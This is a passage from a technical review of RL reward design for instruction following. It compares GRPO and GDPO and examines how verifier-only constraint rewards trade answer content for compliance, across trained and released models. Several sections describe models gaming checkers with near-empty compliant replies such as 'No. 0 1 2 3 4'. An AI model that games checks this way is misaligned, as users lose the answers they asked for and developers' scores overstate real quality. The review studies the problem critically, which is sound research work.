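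Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before rescaling, the advantages in the first case are still −0.71 and +0.71, because the two responses differ on only one reward. In the second case, they differ on both, so the advantages double to −1.41 and +1.41.

This doesn't help when every response gets either the content or the form right but never both. With equal weights, the two normalized rewards then cancel exactly, so GDPO gives no signal, just like GRPO. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO produces nonzero advantages for a group of three responses, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second, but with equal weights those advantages are zero. The model can learn only if the weights are unequal or at least one response does both.

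In experiments comparing the two methods, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. One experiment trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a tool-use task, with rewards for calling the right tool and for using the required output format. GDPO reached 32.81% accuracy and produced the correct format in 80.66% of responses, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% for GRPO. Another possible fix, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, produced the correct format in 0% of responses.

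#### Why the easier reward wins

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning models on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems. With both algorithms, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped at first.

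Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model follow the limit less closely, mainly on the harder problems.

GRPO's normalization may explain this pattern. If two responses to a hard problem are both wrong and only one is short, their total rewards are 0 and 1 with a length weight of 1, or 0 and 0.25 with a weight of 0.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns either pair into −0.71 and +0.71, so the weight on the easier reward has no effect when the responses tie on the harder one. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO showed much the same pattern even though it applies the weights after normalizing.

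A more effective change is to give the length point only if the answer is also correct. The model then gains nothing by shortening a wrong answer. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and MATH, an easier problem set. "Too long" is the share of responses over 4,000 tokens.

| Length point for | Algorithm | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | MATH accuracy | MATH too long |
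|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| Any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| Any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| Short and correct responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Short and correct responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

On MATH, the model could write much less without losing accuracy. On AIME, rewarding every short response lowered accuracy, and making the length point conditional restored it but led to more overlong responses. Rewarding every short response also lowered AIME accuracy in the other two models under GRPO, from 29.8% to 23.1% and from 63.7% to 54.6%. AIME has only 30 problems per year, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the changes in length are far too large to be due to chance.

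If the result carries over to instruction following, developers should give credit for meeting a constraint only after a response passes a content check. The threshold reward and CALIF instead give credit for constraints regardless of content, and add the content bonus only if the response meets at least one constraint. So a response that follows a constraint but doesn't answer the prompt still earns some reward. Guo and colleagues' joint check gives no reward unless both parts succeed. Which reward is easier to earn also depends on the prompt. A strong model can easily avoid commas, but the rule against repeated words is hard to meet except by writing very little.

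### Removing the tradeoff or choosing a point on it

Most of the combined rewards improve constraint satisfaction less than rewarding constraints alone does. On IFBench, the threshold reward kept 24% of the verifier-only gain, and CALIF kept 43%. The joint intent check kept 64% of the gain on IFEval, whose constraints are more familiar to models. LIFT-Train kept 5% of IFTrain's gain on IFBench, though it wasn't designed to teach those constraints. The exception is *VerIF*, where adding a judge to the code checks raised the IFEval score, but the code alone could check only a minority of its training constraints.

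In Yoon and colleagues' sweep of the KL penalty, CALIF met more constraints than the penalty allowed at the same quality. For at least one model, then, CALIF did more than choose a different point on a fixed tradeoff, which a developer could do by adjusting the penalty. The threshold reward has no comparable sweep, so its result could be just a milder version of verifier training.

Constraint satisfaction also overstates the loss from combining rewards, since the verifier-only total includes answers like "config". A fairer measure counts only responses that do everything the user asked. Yoon and colleagues report such a measure on AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts, where a response passes only if a judge finds that it meets every criterion in an expert-written rubric.

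| Model | Before training | Verifier only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.08% | 12.44% | 19.32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, thinking | 23.88% | 23.63% | 26.53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.85% | 29.02% | 34.08% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 41.13% | 44.61% | 46.19% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.69% | 28.44% | 32.92% |

CALIF has the highest pass rate in every row, although the margins for the first and fourth models are small. Protecting the content did not lower the pass rate, because much of the extra compliance from verifier training was in answers that failed in other ways.

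Part of the tradeoff between content and constraints comes from the prompt itself, so no reward can remove it. Even a skilled writer would have to leave things out of a tiramisu recipe that couldn't repeat any words. The developer still has to decide how much content to give up to follow such a rule, whether through a threshold, a bonus or the wording of a judge's instructions.

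## Comparisons of released models: constraint scores against answer quality

Most of the training experiments changed one reward in a small model. Released models are often much larger, and their developers trained them with many rewards at once. Comparing these models can show whether the conflict between constraints and content persists in practice, but it can't isolate the cause.

### Leading models on IFBench

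Yoon and colleagues tested leading models on IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each response answered the request, and their average rating is the quality score.

Every model in the comparison answered well when there was no constraint. Adding one lowered answer quality, and quality fell most in the models that satisfied constraints most often, so these models tended to give worse answers to the constrained prompts. Their good answers without constraints show that they are not simply bad at answering questions.

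The clearest example comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Given only the request, it wrote a substantive explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This response passed the verifier but scored 2.00 for quality. If both scores are averages of three whole-number ratings, as in the main comparison, no judge gave the explanation less than 8 or the short response more than 4.

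This constraint is much milder than the ban on repeated words. The model could have written an explanation without any figures and put the same five numbers at the end, which would have looked odd but passed the verifier and answered the request. A short answer is safer here too, though, because every date or quantity in a long explanation counts toward the five. The example shows that a very capable model can fail to combine two compatible demands. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it was probably chosen because it is striking.

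### How much of the drop is unavoidable

The pattern across models is harder to interpret than the example because the judges don't see the constraint, and some constraints, such as a ban on spaces, lower the quality score of even the best possible response.

Leaving out content to meet a constraint could by itself make compliant models score lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model's answer scores 9 when it ignores the constraint and 6 when it complies as well as possible. A model that complies 40% of the time then averages 7.8, and one that complies 80% of the time averages 6.6. The second model's average falls further below 9, although it never left out more than the constraint required.

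A fairer test would compare two models only on prompts where both passed, since the constraint would then limit both answers. In the small models that Yoon and colleagues trained, quality fell even on prompts where the model passed both before and after training, so the constraint alone could not explain the whole drop. The published comparison of leading models doesn't separate the loss that the constraint makes unavoidable from any further loss, but answers like "No. 0 1 2 3 4" make it likely that both contribute.

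The relationship also depends on which models and prompts are compared. *Olmo 3* gives both IFBench and AlpacaEval 2 scores for nine models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the correlation between the two scores is about +0.6. Across seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it is about +0.9. Weak models do badly on both benchmarks, which can hide a tradeoff among models of similar ability. These correlations don't contradict the results for the leading models, because AlpacaEval 2 prompts have no added constraints, but they show that a high IFBench score isn't a sign of poor answers in general.

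### Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5

In an earlier comparison, Pyatkin and colleagues looked for the tradeoff within each of four released models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Gemini model, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and Tülu 3 70B. For each model, they correlated whether an IFBench response passed the verifier with GPT-4.1's rating of how well it answered the request. The correlation was highest for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5 72B, but they don't give the size of either.

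A negative correlation means that a model's compliant responses tend to be its worse answers, and Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 focuses on the constraint rather than the request. The evidence that Tülu 3 favors the request over the constraint is weaker. A model that did so would often give good answers that fail the verifier, which would lower its correlation. A high correlation would also fit a model that gives good, compliant answers to easy prompts and does badly on both measures when prompts are hard.

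Another possible reason Qwen2.5 looks more focused on constraints is that it is better at meeting difficult ones. If a model passes only easy constraints, its compliant answers lose little content. A model that also passes hard ones will sometimes comply where no writer could have produced a good answer, which lowers the correlation. When the same researchers collected responses for their DPO experiment, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model met every constraint in 26% of cases, compared with 15% for Tülu 3 70B.

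Training with verifier rewards also doesn't guarantee that a model will favor constraints. Tülu 3's last training stage included such rewards, although in the 8-billion-parameter version that stage changed compliance only slightly.

### Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing checkpoints of the same model avoids most of the differences between developers. This is possible with the Olmo 3 family because its developers released the models from each training stage. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, one taken after DPO and the other after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more IFBench constraints but gave lower-quality answers.

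The later models' responses were also less probable under the DPO checkpoint when it saw only the request, so they were less like what that earlier model would write without a constraint. This probability would fall somewhat for any model that started complying with unusual rules, so the drop is weaker evidence of bad answers than the judges' ratings.

The developers reported how each training stage affected two of the models, both of which reason before answering. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length.

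| Checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 | 57.6 |
| 7B, after DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 | 62.7 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| 32B, after supervised fine-tuning | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| 32B, after DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 |
| 32B, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
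| 32B, after 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 78.1 |

In the 32B model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.5 points and slightly lowered both compliance scores. Reinforcement learning then nearly doubled the IFBench score but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by the same 9.5 points. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell 4.4 points in the first 750 steps and another 5.1 by the end of training, while math scores kept improving. AlpacaEval 2 prompts have no added constraints, so the decline can't come from judges not seeing a constraint. A simple preference for long answers is also an unlikely explanation, because the score is adjusted for length.

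The 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 score, by contrast, rose by 1.5 points during reinforcement learning, which is close to the usual variation between runs. So a large gain in compliance doesn't always make a model worse at ordinary requests. Such a model can still write poor answers when a prompt contains a constraint, which AlpacaEval 2 would not detect.

Compliance fell slightly in both models after DPO, even though the preferred responses in the training pairs probably met more constraints on average. The developers took every preferred response from Qwen3 32B, which scores 87.4 on IFEval, and every rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, which scores 62.3. About 11% of the prompts also came from datasets designed to teach constraints. One possible reason for the drop is that the two responses differed in so many ways that constraints were only a small part of what DPO taught. Because the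 pairs don't record human preferences, the result is only indirect evidence about training on human judgments.

#### Why the constraint reward is a suspect and not the proven cause

The reinforcement learning stage mixed four kinds of prompts. For the reasoning models, *Olmo 3* lists 104,869 prompts: 29% with constraints on form, 29% mathematics, 22% programming and 20% general chat. Any of the four kinds could have changed how the models write.

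The constraint reward is still the most likely cause of the lower quality on IFBench prompts. The reward for good answers on chat prompts should have raised quality, and the controlled runs with constraint rewards alone also showed higher compliance and lower quality. But a combination of rewards can have effects that none has alone, and the developers also removed the KL penalty. They found that this "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training", which seems inconsistent with the lower quality on constrained prompts. Since the data and code are public, other researchers could repeat the stage without the constraint prompts and see whether quality still falls.

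### What developers disclose about their rewards

Olmo 3's constraint reward is 1 if a response meets every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise. For chat prompts, a judge (Qwen3 32B with reasoning turned off) gives a score from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing the response with a reference answer. The mixture rewards content and constraint-following on different prompts, so a model can earn the full reward by writing helpful answers to chat prompts and empty but compliant ones to constraint prompts.

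The constraint-only run in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* reuses Olmo 3's constraint prompts to train what the developers call an "IF expert". The reward runs from 0 to 10 in proportion to the share of constraints met, so a response that meets four of five earns 8, whereas it would earn nothing under Olmo 3's rule. (The Instella developers write that Olmo 3 also gives partial credit, but the Olmo 3 team describes an all-or-nothing reward.) To earn anything, a response must also contain a properly marked block of reasoning, which is another check on form.

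*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. For tasks that are easy to check, DeepSeek used simple programs as verifiers. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons about a response and assesses it against a rubric. The model being trained also does this judging, and reinforcement learning improves its judgment along with its answers.

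In their account of post-training, the developers don't say how they scored responses to prompts that combine an open-ended request with a checkable constraint. The programs alone may have scored these responses, or the generative reward model may have judged the content too. The developers describe the reward model's scoring as robust, but they mention no safeguard against responses that pass a form check without answering the request. Readers therefore can't tell from the account whether "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would have earned a high reward in training.

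A later step could have spread such a habit. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the final model $\pi_\theta$ writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big]$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. This penalizes the final model for writing text that a specialist considers unlikely. The developers explain that the model learns from whichever specialist suits the task. For a physics question with a limit on numbers, that could well be the instruction-following specialist. If that specialist had learned to write very little under such limits, the final model would learn to do the same, even if other specialists explain physics well.

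NVIDIA combined the two approaches. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage covering instruction following, chat, mathematics, programming, safety and other tasks, followed by distillation from more than ten specialist models. NVIDIA also released a generative reward model that it used for RLHF. Yoon and colleagues cite Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 as examples of models that were trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following and tend to combine high constraint satisfaction with low response quality. With so many training stages and teachers, that pattern can't be attributed to one reward.

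These are the more open developers. Companies that keep their model weights private usually publish less about their training, so a comparison of leading models can't reliably sort them by how much verifier training they had.

### What a constraint-only ranking rewards

Public rankings often report only the constraint satisfaction side of the tradeoff. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports measure instruction following by IFBench's constraint satisfaction alone. If a prompt requires exactly five numbers, "No. 0 1 2 3 4" gets full credit on this measure, while an excellent explanation with six numbers gets none.

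Scoring programs cost little to run, give the same result every time and aren't biased toward long answers. But ranking models by these programs' scores gives developers a reason to choose the more compliant model, regardless of answer quality. In the CALIF experiments, the versions trained on verifier rewards alone would rank above the CALIF versions on IFBench, even though a judge usually preferred the CALIF versions' answers. A developer who expected buyers to see only the IFBench score would have a commercial reason to release the versions with worse answers. This incentive has probably weakened since Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from its overall index.

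Developers may also use the same programs to reward a model during training and to score it in evaluation. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, the constraint verifier that supplies the reward also scores the model on IFEval and IFBench, but without partial credit. Any trick that earns reward without answering the request can therefore raise the published score too.

Publishing an answer-quality score beside the constraint score can reveal weaknesses that a ranking on constraints alone would hide. The Olmo 3 developers list AlpacaEval 2 beside IFBench and point out the five-point drop during the extended run. Their table shows that the final 32B model is 31 points ahead of Qwen3 32B on IFBench but 6.5 points behind it on AlpacaEval 2. But only rating the constrained responses themselves can reveal a model that answers well only when prompts contain no constraints. Those ratings are again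 subject to the judge's biases, and the judge's instructions should at least state which constraint the response had to meet.

It is also uncertain how well an IFBench ranking predicts users' experience. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem unnatural or contrived, partly because they used only ones that a program can check. Few people want an answer without spaces, so a benchmark full of such rules probably exaggerates how often a model has to choose between complying and answering. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro also left out the explanation when asked for exactly five numbers, a constraint that leaves plenty of room for one.

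## Lost content under trivial constraints: tuned models against base models

A model can answer fully without commas, so one that writes far less when commas are banned is losing content unnecessarily. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues measured this loss in seven post-trained models. They also tested base models, which have only been pretrained, and concluded that instruction tuning causes the loss. They use "instruction tuning" to mean supervised fine-tuning, often followed by preference training.

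### Seven tuned models under eight bans

The team wrote 40 questions that call for several paragraphs, on topics such as photosynthesis, job interviews and electric cars. To each question they added one of eight constraints: no commas, no colons, no semicolons, no lists, no "the", no linking words such as "however", and two combinations of these. GPT-4o then compared each constrained answer with the tested model's unconstrained answer, presented in random order, and rated both for comprehensiveness from 1 to 10.

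| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Pairs in which the ordinary answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −48.1% | 99.7% |

(The paper's headline range of 14% to 48% mixes two judges. The 14% is Mistral's loss according to GPT-4o mini.)

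The models mostly obeyed the bans. Potraghloo and colleagues report compliance rates above 90% on seven of the eight constraints for each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The lowest rate was 66%, for Llama under the ban on colons.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more content than the 8-billion one, but the two come from different releases with different post-training, so size may not explain the difference. None of the seven models is among the leading models of late 2026.

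Banning commas did the most damage of any single constraint, cutting Qwen2.5's average rating from 8.97 to 2.60. Banning semicolons lowered ratings by 42% for Qwen2.5 and 26% for Llama 8B, which is more surprising because ordinary answers contain few semicolons. Potraghloo and colleagues argue that tuning teaches models a few standard layouts, which become unavailable when common tokens are banned. But a model that can't use semicolons can still use headings, bold type and numbered steps. Perhaps almost any added prohibition pushes these models toward a short, plain answer. Banning a character that no English answer contains would test this.

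Some constraints that companies use had similar effects. When the prompt told Qwen2.5 not to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from 448 to 113 words on average and lost 40% of their comprehensiveness. Llama 8B's answers lost 18% under the same constraint. When the prompt asked for a formal tone, Qwen2.5's answers lost 20% and Llama 8B's lost 13%.

The loss also appeared on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that includes mathematics, coding and role-play. Under three of the bans, Qwen2.5 lost 41% and Llama 8B lost 17%. Llama's mathematics answers lost nothing, perhaps because they were already short.

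### Human ratings and factual claims

Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering compared 960 pairs of answers from Mistral, Llama 8B and Qwen2.5, without knowing which answers came from constrained prompts. They rated the constrained answers 17%, 27% and 47% lower on comprehensiveness, respectively, close to the judge's figures.

The raters also scored other aspects of the information, such as coverage and correctness, along with two surface features, conciseness and readability. Potraghloo and colleagues report that the information scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as the surface scores, and take this as evidence that the raters weren't just reacting to length or formatting. Their information average leaves out correctness, which fell least. Including it lowers the ratios to between 1.3 and 2.0.

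Oddly, the raters found the shorter answers less concise and less correct. They may have liked the fuller answers overall and so rated them higher on every criterion. The raters clearly preferred the ordinary answers, but their ratings don't separate content from presentation very well.

Counting factual claims was meant to avoid this problem. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 claims from each ordinary answer and checked which of them also appeared in the constrained answer. On average, 49.8% did, with 57% for Llama, 54% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen2.5.

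These figures probably overstate the loss. When Mistral couldn't use lists, its answers were 5% longer than its ordinary ones, and the judge rated them only 3% less comprehensive. Yet they contained 59% of the original claims. Two answers to the same question naturally include different facts, and the count excludes new ones. Potraghloo and colleagues did not compare two ordinary answers, which would show how much overlap to expect. If 59% is typical for ordinary answers, only Qwen2.5 clearly lost many of its main claims. Llama and Mistral may have lost mostly examples and explanation, which a list of 11 to 20 claims would largely leave out.

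### Scoring answers alone or side by side

The measured loss depends heavily on whether the judge scores answers separately or side by side. GPT-4o mini rated Llama 8B's constrained answers 3.5% below its ordinary ones when it scored each answer separately, but 23.4% below when it compared them side by side. For the ban on lists, the drop was zero with separate scoring and 12.9% with side-by-side comparison.

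Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that scoring each answer on its own misses most of the damage. A short answer to a question about vaccines can be accurate and clear, and without another answer for comparison, a judge may not notice what it leaves out. Many published quality scores for constrained answers could therefore be too high. Scoring answers this way can still detect a large loss, as it did in the verifier-training experiments by Yoon and colleagues.

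But the two judging prompts also set different criteria. The judge that read one answer at a time scored informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was told to ignore formatting. The side-by-side judge scored comprehensiveness and usefulness. It was told to use the whole scale, and its scoring guide rewarded "structured explanation". These differences must account for some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4%.

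Side-by-side scoring can also exaggerate the loss. GPT-4o mini gave Mistral's ordinary answers an average of 8.15 when it saw them beside answers without lists, and 8.90 beside the much weaker answers without commas or colons. The 40 questions were the same, so comparison with a weaker answer seems to have raised the ordinary answer's score. It probably also lowered the constrained answer's score. The real loss for Llama 8B therefore probably lies between its two figures, and using the same criteria in both formats would narrow the range.

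### Writing first and removing commas later

Potraghloo and colleagues call the loss a "planning failure". The model can write a full answer without commas, but when the prompt combines the ban with the question, it starts on a short answer and never gets to the details. The term means that the model's processing of the prompt largely settles how long and detailed the answer will be, and doesn't imply deliberate planning.

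In a test of this, three models answered ten questions freely and then rewrote each answer without commas or without "the". The table shows the length of the rewrites as a share of the original answers' length.

| Model | Constraint given with the question | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13% | 59% |

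Qwen2.5's ordinary answer to a question about how vaccines work had 402 words in seven numbered steps. With "the" banned from the start, the model wrote a single 55-word paragraph. Its rewrite of the ordinary answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps.

This is good evidence that the models could have written more under the constraint. It would be stronger if the team had reported compliance rates for the rewrites as well as length, because a rewrite that left in some commas would stay long too. The rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive, which the one-step prompt did not. Adding that instruction to the one-step prompt would show how much of the recovery came from it. Qwen2.5 recovered only 40% of its length without commas, so the comma ban may be partly beyond its ability.

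*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also measured the quality of models' answers when they were asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Requesting LaTeX lowered a judge's score for Qwen3 32B's writing by 6.8 points, and removing the markup before judging didn't help. When the model wrote freely first and converted the text afterward, the drop was only 0.5 points. On mathematics, science and logic problems, this two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two.

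Thinking before answering recovered most of the lost accuracy on the reasoning problems but didn't help with writing. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B's drop for LaTeX was 8.4 points. A written draft may help because it already contains the content, which private reasoning about an essay doesn't necessarily include.

Lee and colleagues also found that three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy on the reasoning problems when asked for a particular format. The writing test didn't include those models, so it is unclear whether they also keep the content of long explanations.

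Potraghloo and colleagues considered another explanation, that models avoid full answers without commas because such text is so unusual. They used the base models to measure each answer's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. The full rewrites had 1.15 times the perplexity of ordinary answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, so long text without commas is not very unusual for these two models. For Qwen2.5 the ratio was 2.54, in line with its weaker recovery.

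They also argue that the models can't be choosing short answers for their higher probability, because the short answers weren't more predictable than the rewrites. But Mistral's short answers were more predictable, with a perplexity of 2.2 compared with 2.8 for its rewrites. Perplexity is also a per-token average, so a short answer with a higher perplexity than a longer rewrite can still be more probable as a whole.

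### Predicting length before the first word

If a model settles the length of its answer while reading the prompt, its internal activity at that point should predict the length. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Potraghloo and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict how long the answer would be. They used 120 prompts for each tuned model, asking each of the 40 questions with no constraint, with commas banned, and with "the" banned.

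The results are $R^2$ values, where 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average length, and negative values mean worse predictions than that. The best layer reached 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama 8B, 0.85 for Olmo 3, 0.93 for Qwen2.5 and 0.94 for Qwen3. Models that lost more content generally had higher values.

The probe may only be detecting the ban, though. A third of the prompts have no ban and get long answers, while the rest have one and get short answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that answers average 400 words without a ban and 50 with one, with a standard deviation of 80 words within each group. A probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a ban would reach an $R^2$ of 0.81. If answers under a ban averaged 200 words instead, its $R^2$ would be 0.58. So $R^2$ would rise with the severity of the loss even if the hidden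 state contained no other information about length.

Other work shows that a probe could easily find the ban. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at the end of a prompt with an instruction, subtracted the hidden state at the end of the same prompt without it, and averaged the differences over many prompts. When they added this average to a model's hidden states, the model followed format instructions missing from its prompt about 30% of the time, up from about 10%. The hidden state at the end of the prompt therefore contains usable information about the instruction.

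The probe's success in early layers supports the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5, the probe reached 0.77 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. In *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, probes for response length barely worked in the early layers and improved only around layer 10. A fairer test of planning would be whether the probe can predict differences in length among prompts that all contain the same ban.

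For the base versions of Llama and Qwen2.5, $R^2$ was negative at every layer, with best values of −4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen2.5. Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates the signal. But they had only 30 samples for each base model, and each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit chance patterns and then fail on new prompts. An $R^2$ of −4.04 means the probe's squared errors were about five times those of always guessing the average, which suggests a badly fitted probe more than a missing signal.

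Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did find the signal in base models. When they predicted the length of answers to ordinary prompts, without bans, the correlations were positive for base models but weaker than for tuned ones. Tuning seems to strengthen a signal that already exists. Their probes were small neural networks and their base models saw example answers first, and either difference could also have helped them find the signal.

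### What the base models lose

The comparison of the answers themselves is better evidence that tuning matters. These are GPT-4o's average comprehensiveness ratings across the eight constraints:

| Model | Base, ordinary | Base, constrained | Tuned, ordinary | Tuned, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | 8.89 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | 8.97 | 4.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | 8.28 | 6.84 |

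The tuned models lost more in every family, but the base models had less to lose. Their ordinary answers were often repetitive and poorly organized, and a ban on lists sometimes improved them. Tuned Llama and Mistral still got higher ratings under the bans than their base versions got without any. For these two, the constraints removed much of what tuning had added but didn't leave the model worse than before tuning. (The judge rated base and tuned answers in separate pairs, so comparisons between them are rough.)

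Qwen2.5's tuned version, however, wrote less comprehensive answers under the bans than its base version did, a result that a higher starting point can't explain.

The averages also obscure some large losses in base models. With "the" banned, base Llama lost 23% and base Mistral lost 24%, about the same as their tuned versions (24% and 20%). Potraghloo and colleagues' description, "small, inconsistent effects", fits the averages better than these cases.

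A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report whether the base models obeyed. A ban on commas won't make a base model write less if the model ignores it. If base Qwen2.5 kept using commas, its steady ratings show only that it hadn't learned to follow the instruction. Comparing only answers that obey the ban would rule out this explanation.

Even if tuning does cause the loss, the comparison can't show which part of tuning is responsible, because the tuned models differ from their base versions by all of their post-training at once. Supervised fine-tuning could teach a standard way of answering that fails under a ban. Preference training could strengthen that style, since reward models favor lists and detail. Training on constraint prompts, by imitation or with verifiers, could also teach models to answer briefly whenever a prompt contains a prohibition. That would fit the losses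 under the semicolon ban, but the experiment doesn't test it. Potraghloo and colleagues describe the opening phrase that triggers a full answer as "RLHF-trained", although they didn't compare any model before and after RLHF.

### Checkpoints that could separate the stages

A better test could use the checkpoints that Lambert and colleagues released with *Tülu 3* (2024). They were saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and all are built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three base models in the collapse study. Running the 40 questions and eight bans on the base model and the three checkpoints would show at which stage the loss begins. A large loss after supervised fine-tuning would mean that preference training isn't necessary to cause it. If the loss grew mainly after DPO, the preference data would be the likely cause.

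Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which lost 38%, could be tested in the same way, but the results would be harder to interpret. According to *Olmo 3*, its supervised training started from a model that had already learned from long reasoning traces, so the first step combines two rounds of imitation. The developers also limited the length difference between preferred and rejected responses to 100 tokens in the chat part of the preference data, so its DPO stage may favor long answers less than ordinary preference training does. The family's constraint-only model, RL-Zero-IF, skipped both supervised training and DPO. If it also wrote much less under a comma ban, neither stage would be necessary for the loss.

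Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the Olmo 3 checkpoints in this way to study a different problem, the tendency of post-trained models to give similar answers each time they see the same prompt. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

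| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |

Instruct and Think went through the same three kinds of training, but DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data and to how much diversity each model had at the start of each stage. The loss of content under constraints may also depend on the data. If so, a result from Tülu 3 alone would show which stage causes the loss in that recipe, but might not hold for Qwen2.5.

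### Deleting "helpful" from the prompt

In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) asked nine models to explain concepts such as recursion and impressionism in exactly 35 words. The prompts came in five lengths, from about 2 words to about 135, and compliance was worst at about 27 words. Baxi attributes this to helpfulness learned through RLHF and reports that an "RLHF ablation" improved compliance by 598% on average. However, the experiment did not change any model's training, so it did not directly test preference training.

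The ablation removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" answers. The models' weights stayed the same, so any effect of RLHF remained. The experiment shows that models follow a word limit better when the prompt doesn't also ask for a comprehensive answer. If anything, the result counts against Baxi's explanation, because the same trained models scored almost perfectly once the conflicting request was gone.

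The paper's figures also contradict one another. Average compliance with the 27-word prompts is 6.54 out of 10 in one place, but between 0.08 and 0.29 out of 1 for every model in the ablation table. Only three of the nine models in the methods section appear in that table, and the reported number of experiments is sometimes 72 and sometimes 81. Baxi describes a 24-word answer as "near-perfect" compliance with the 35-word requirement, although the paper's scoring guide would give it 4 or 5 out of 10. A two-word prompt cannot state a 35-word limit, so it is unclear what the high compliance scores for the shortest prompts measure.

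## Forced-choice tests: which requirement is given up when both cannot hold

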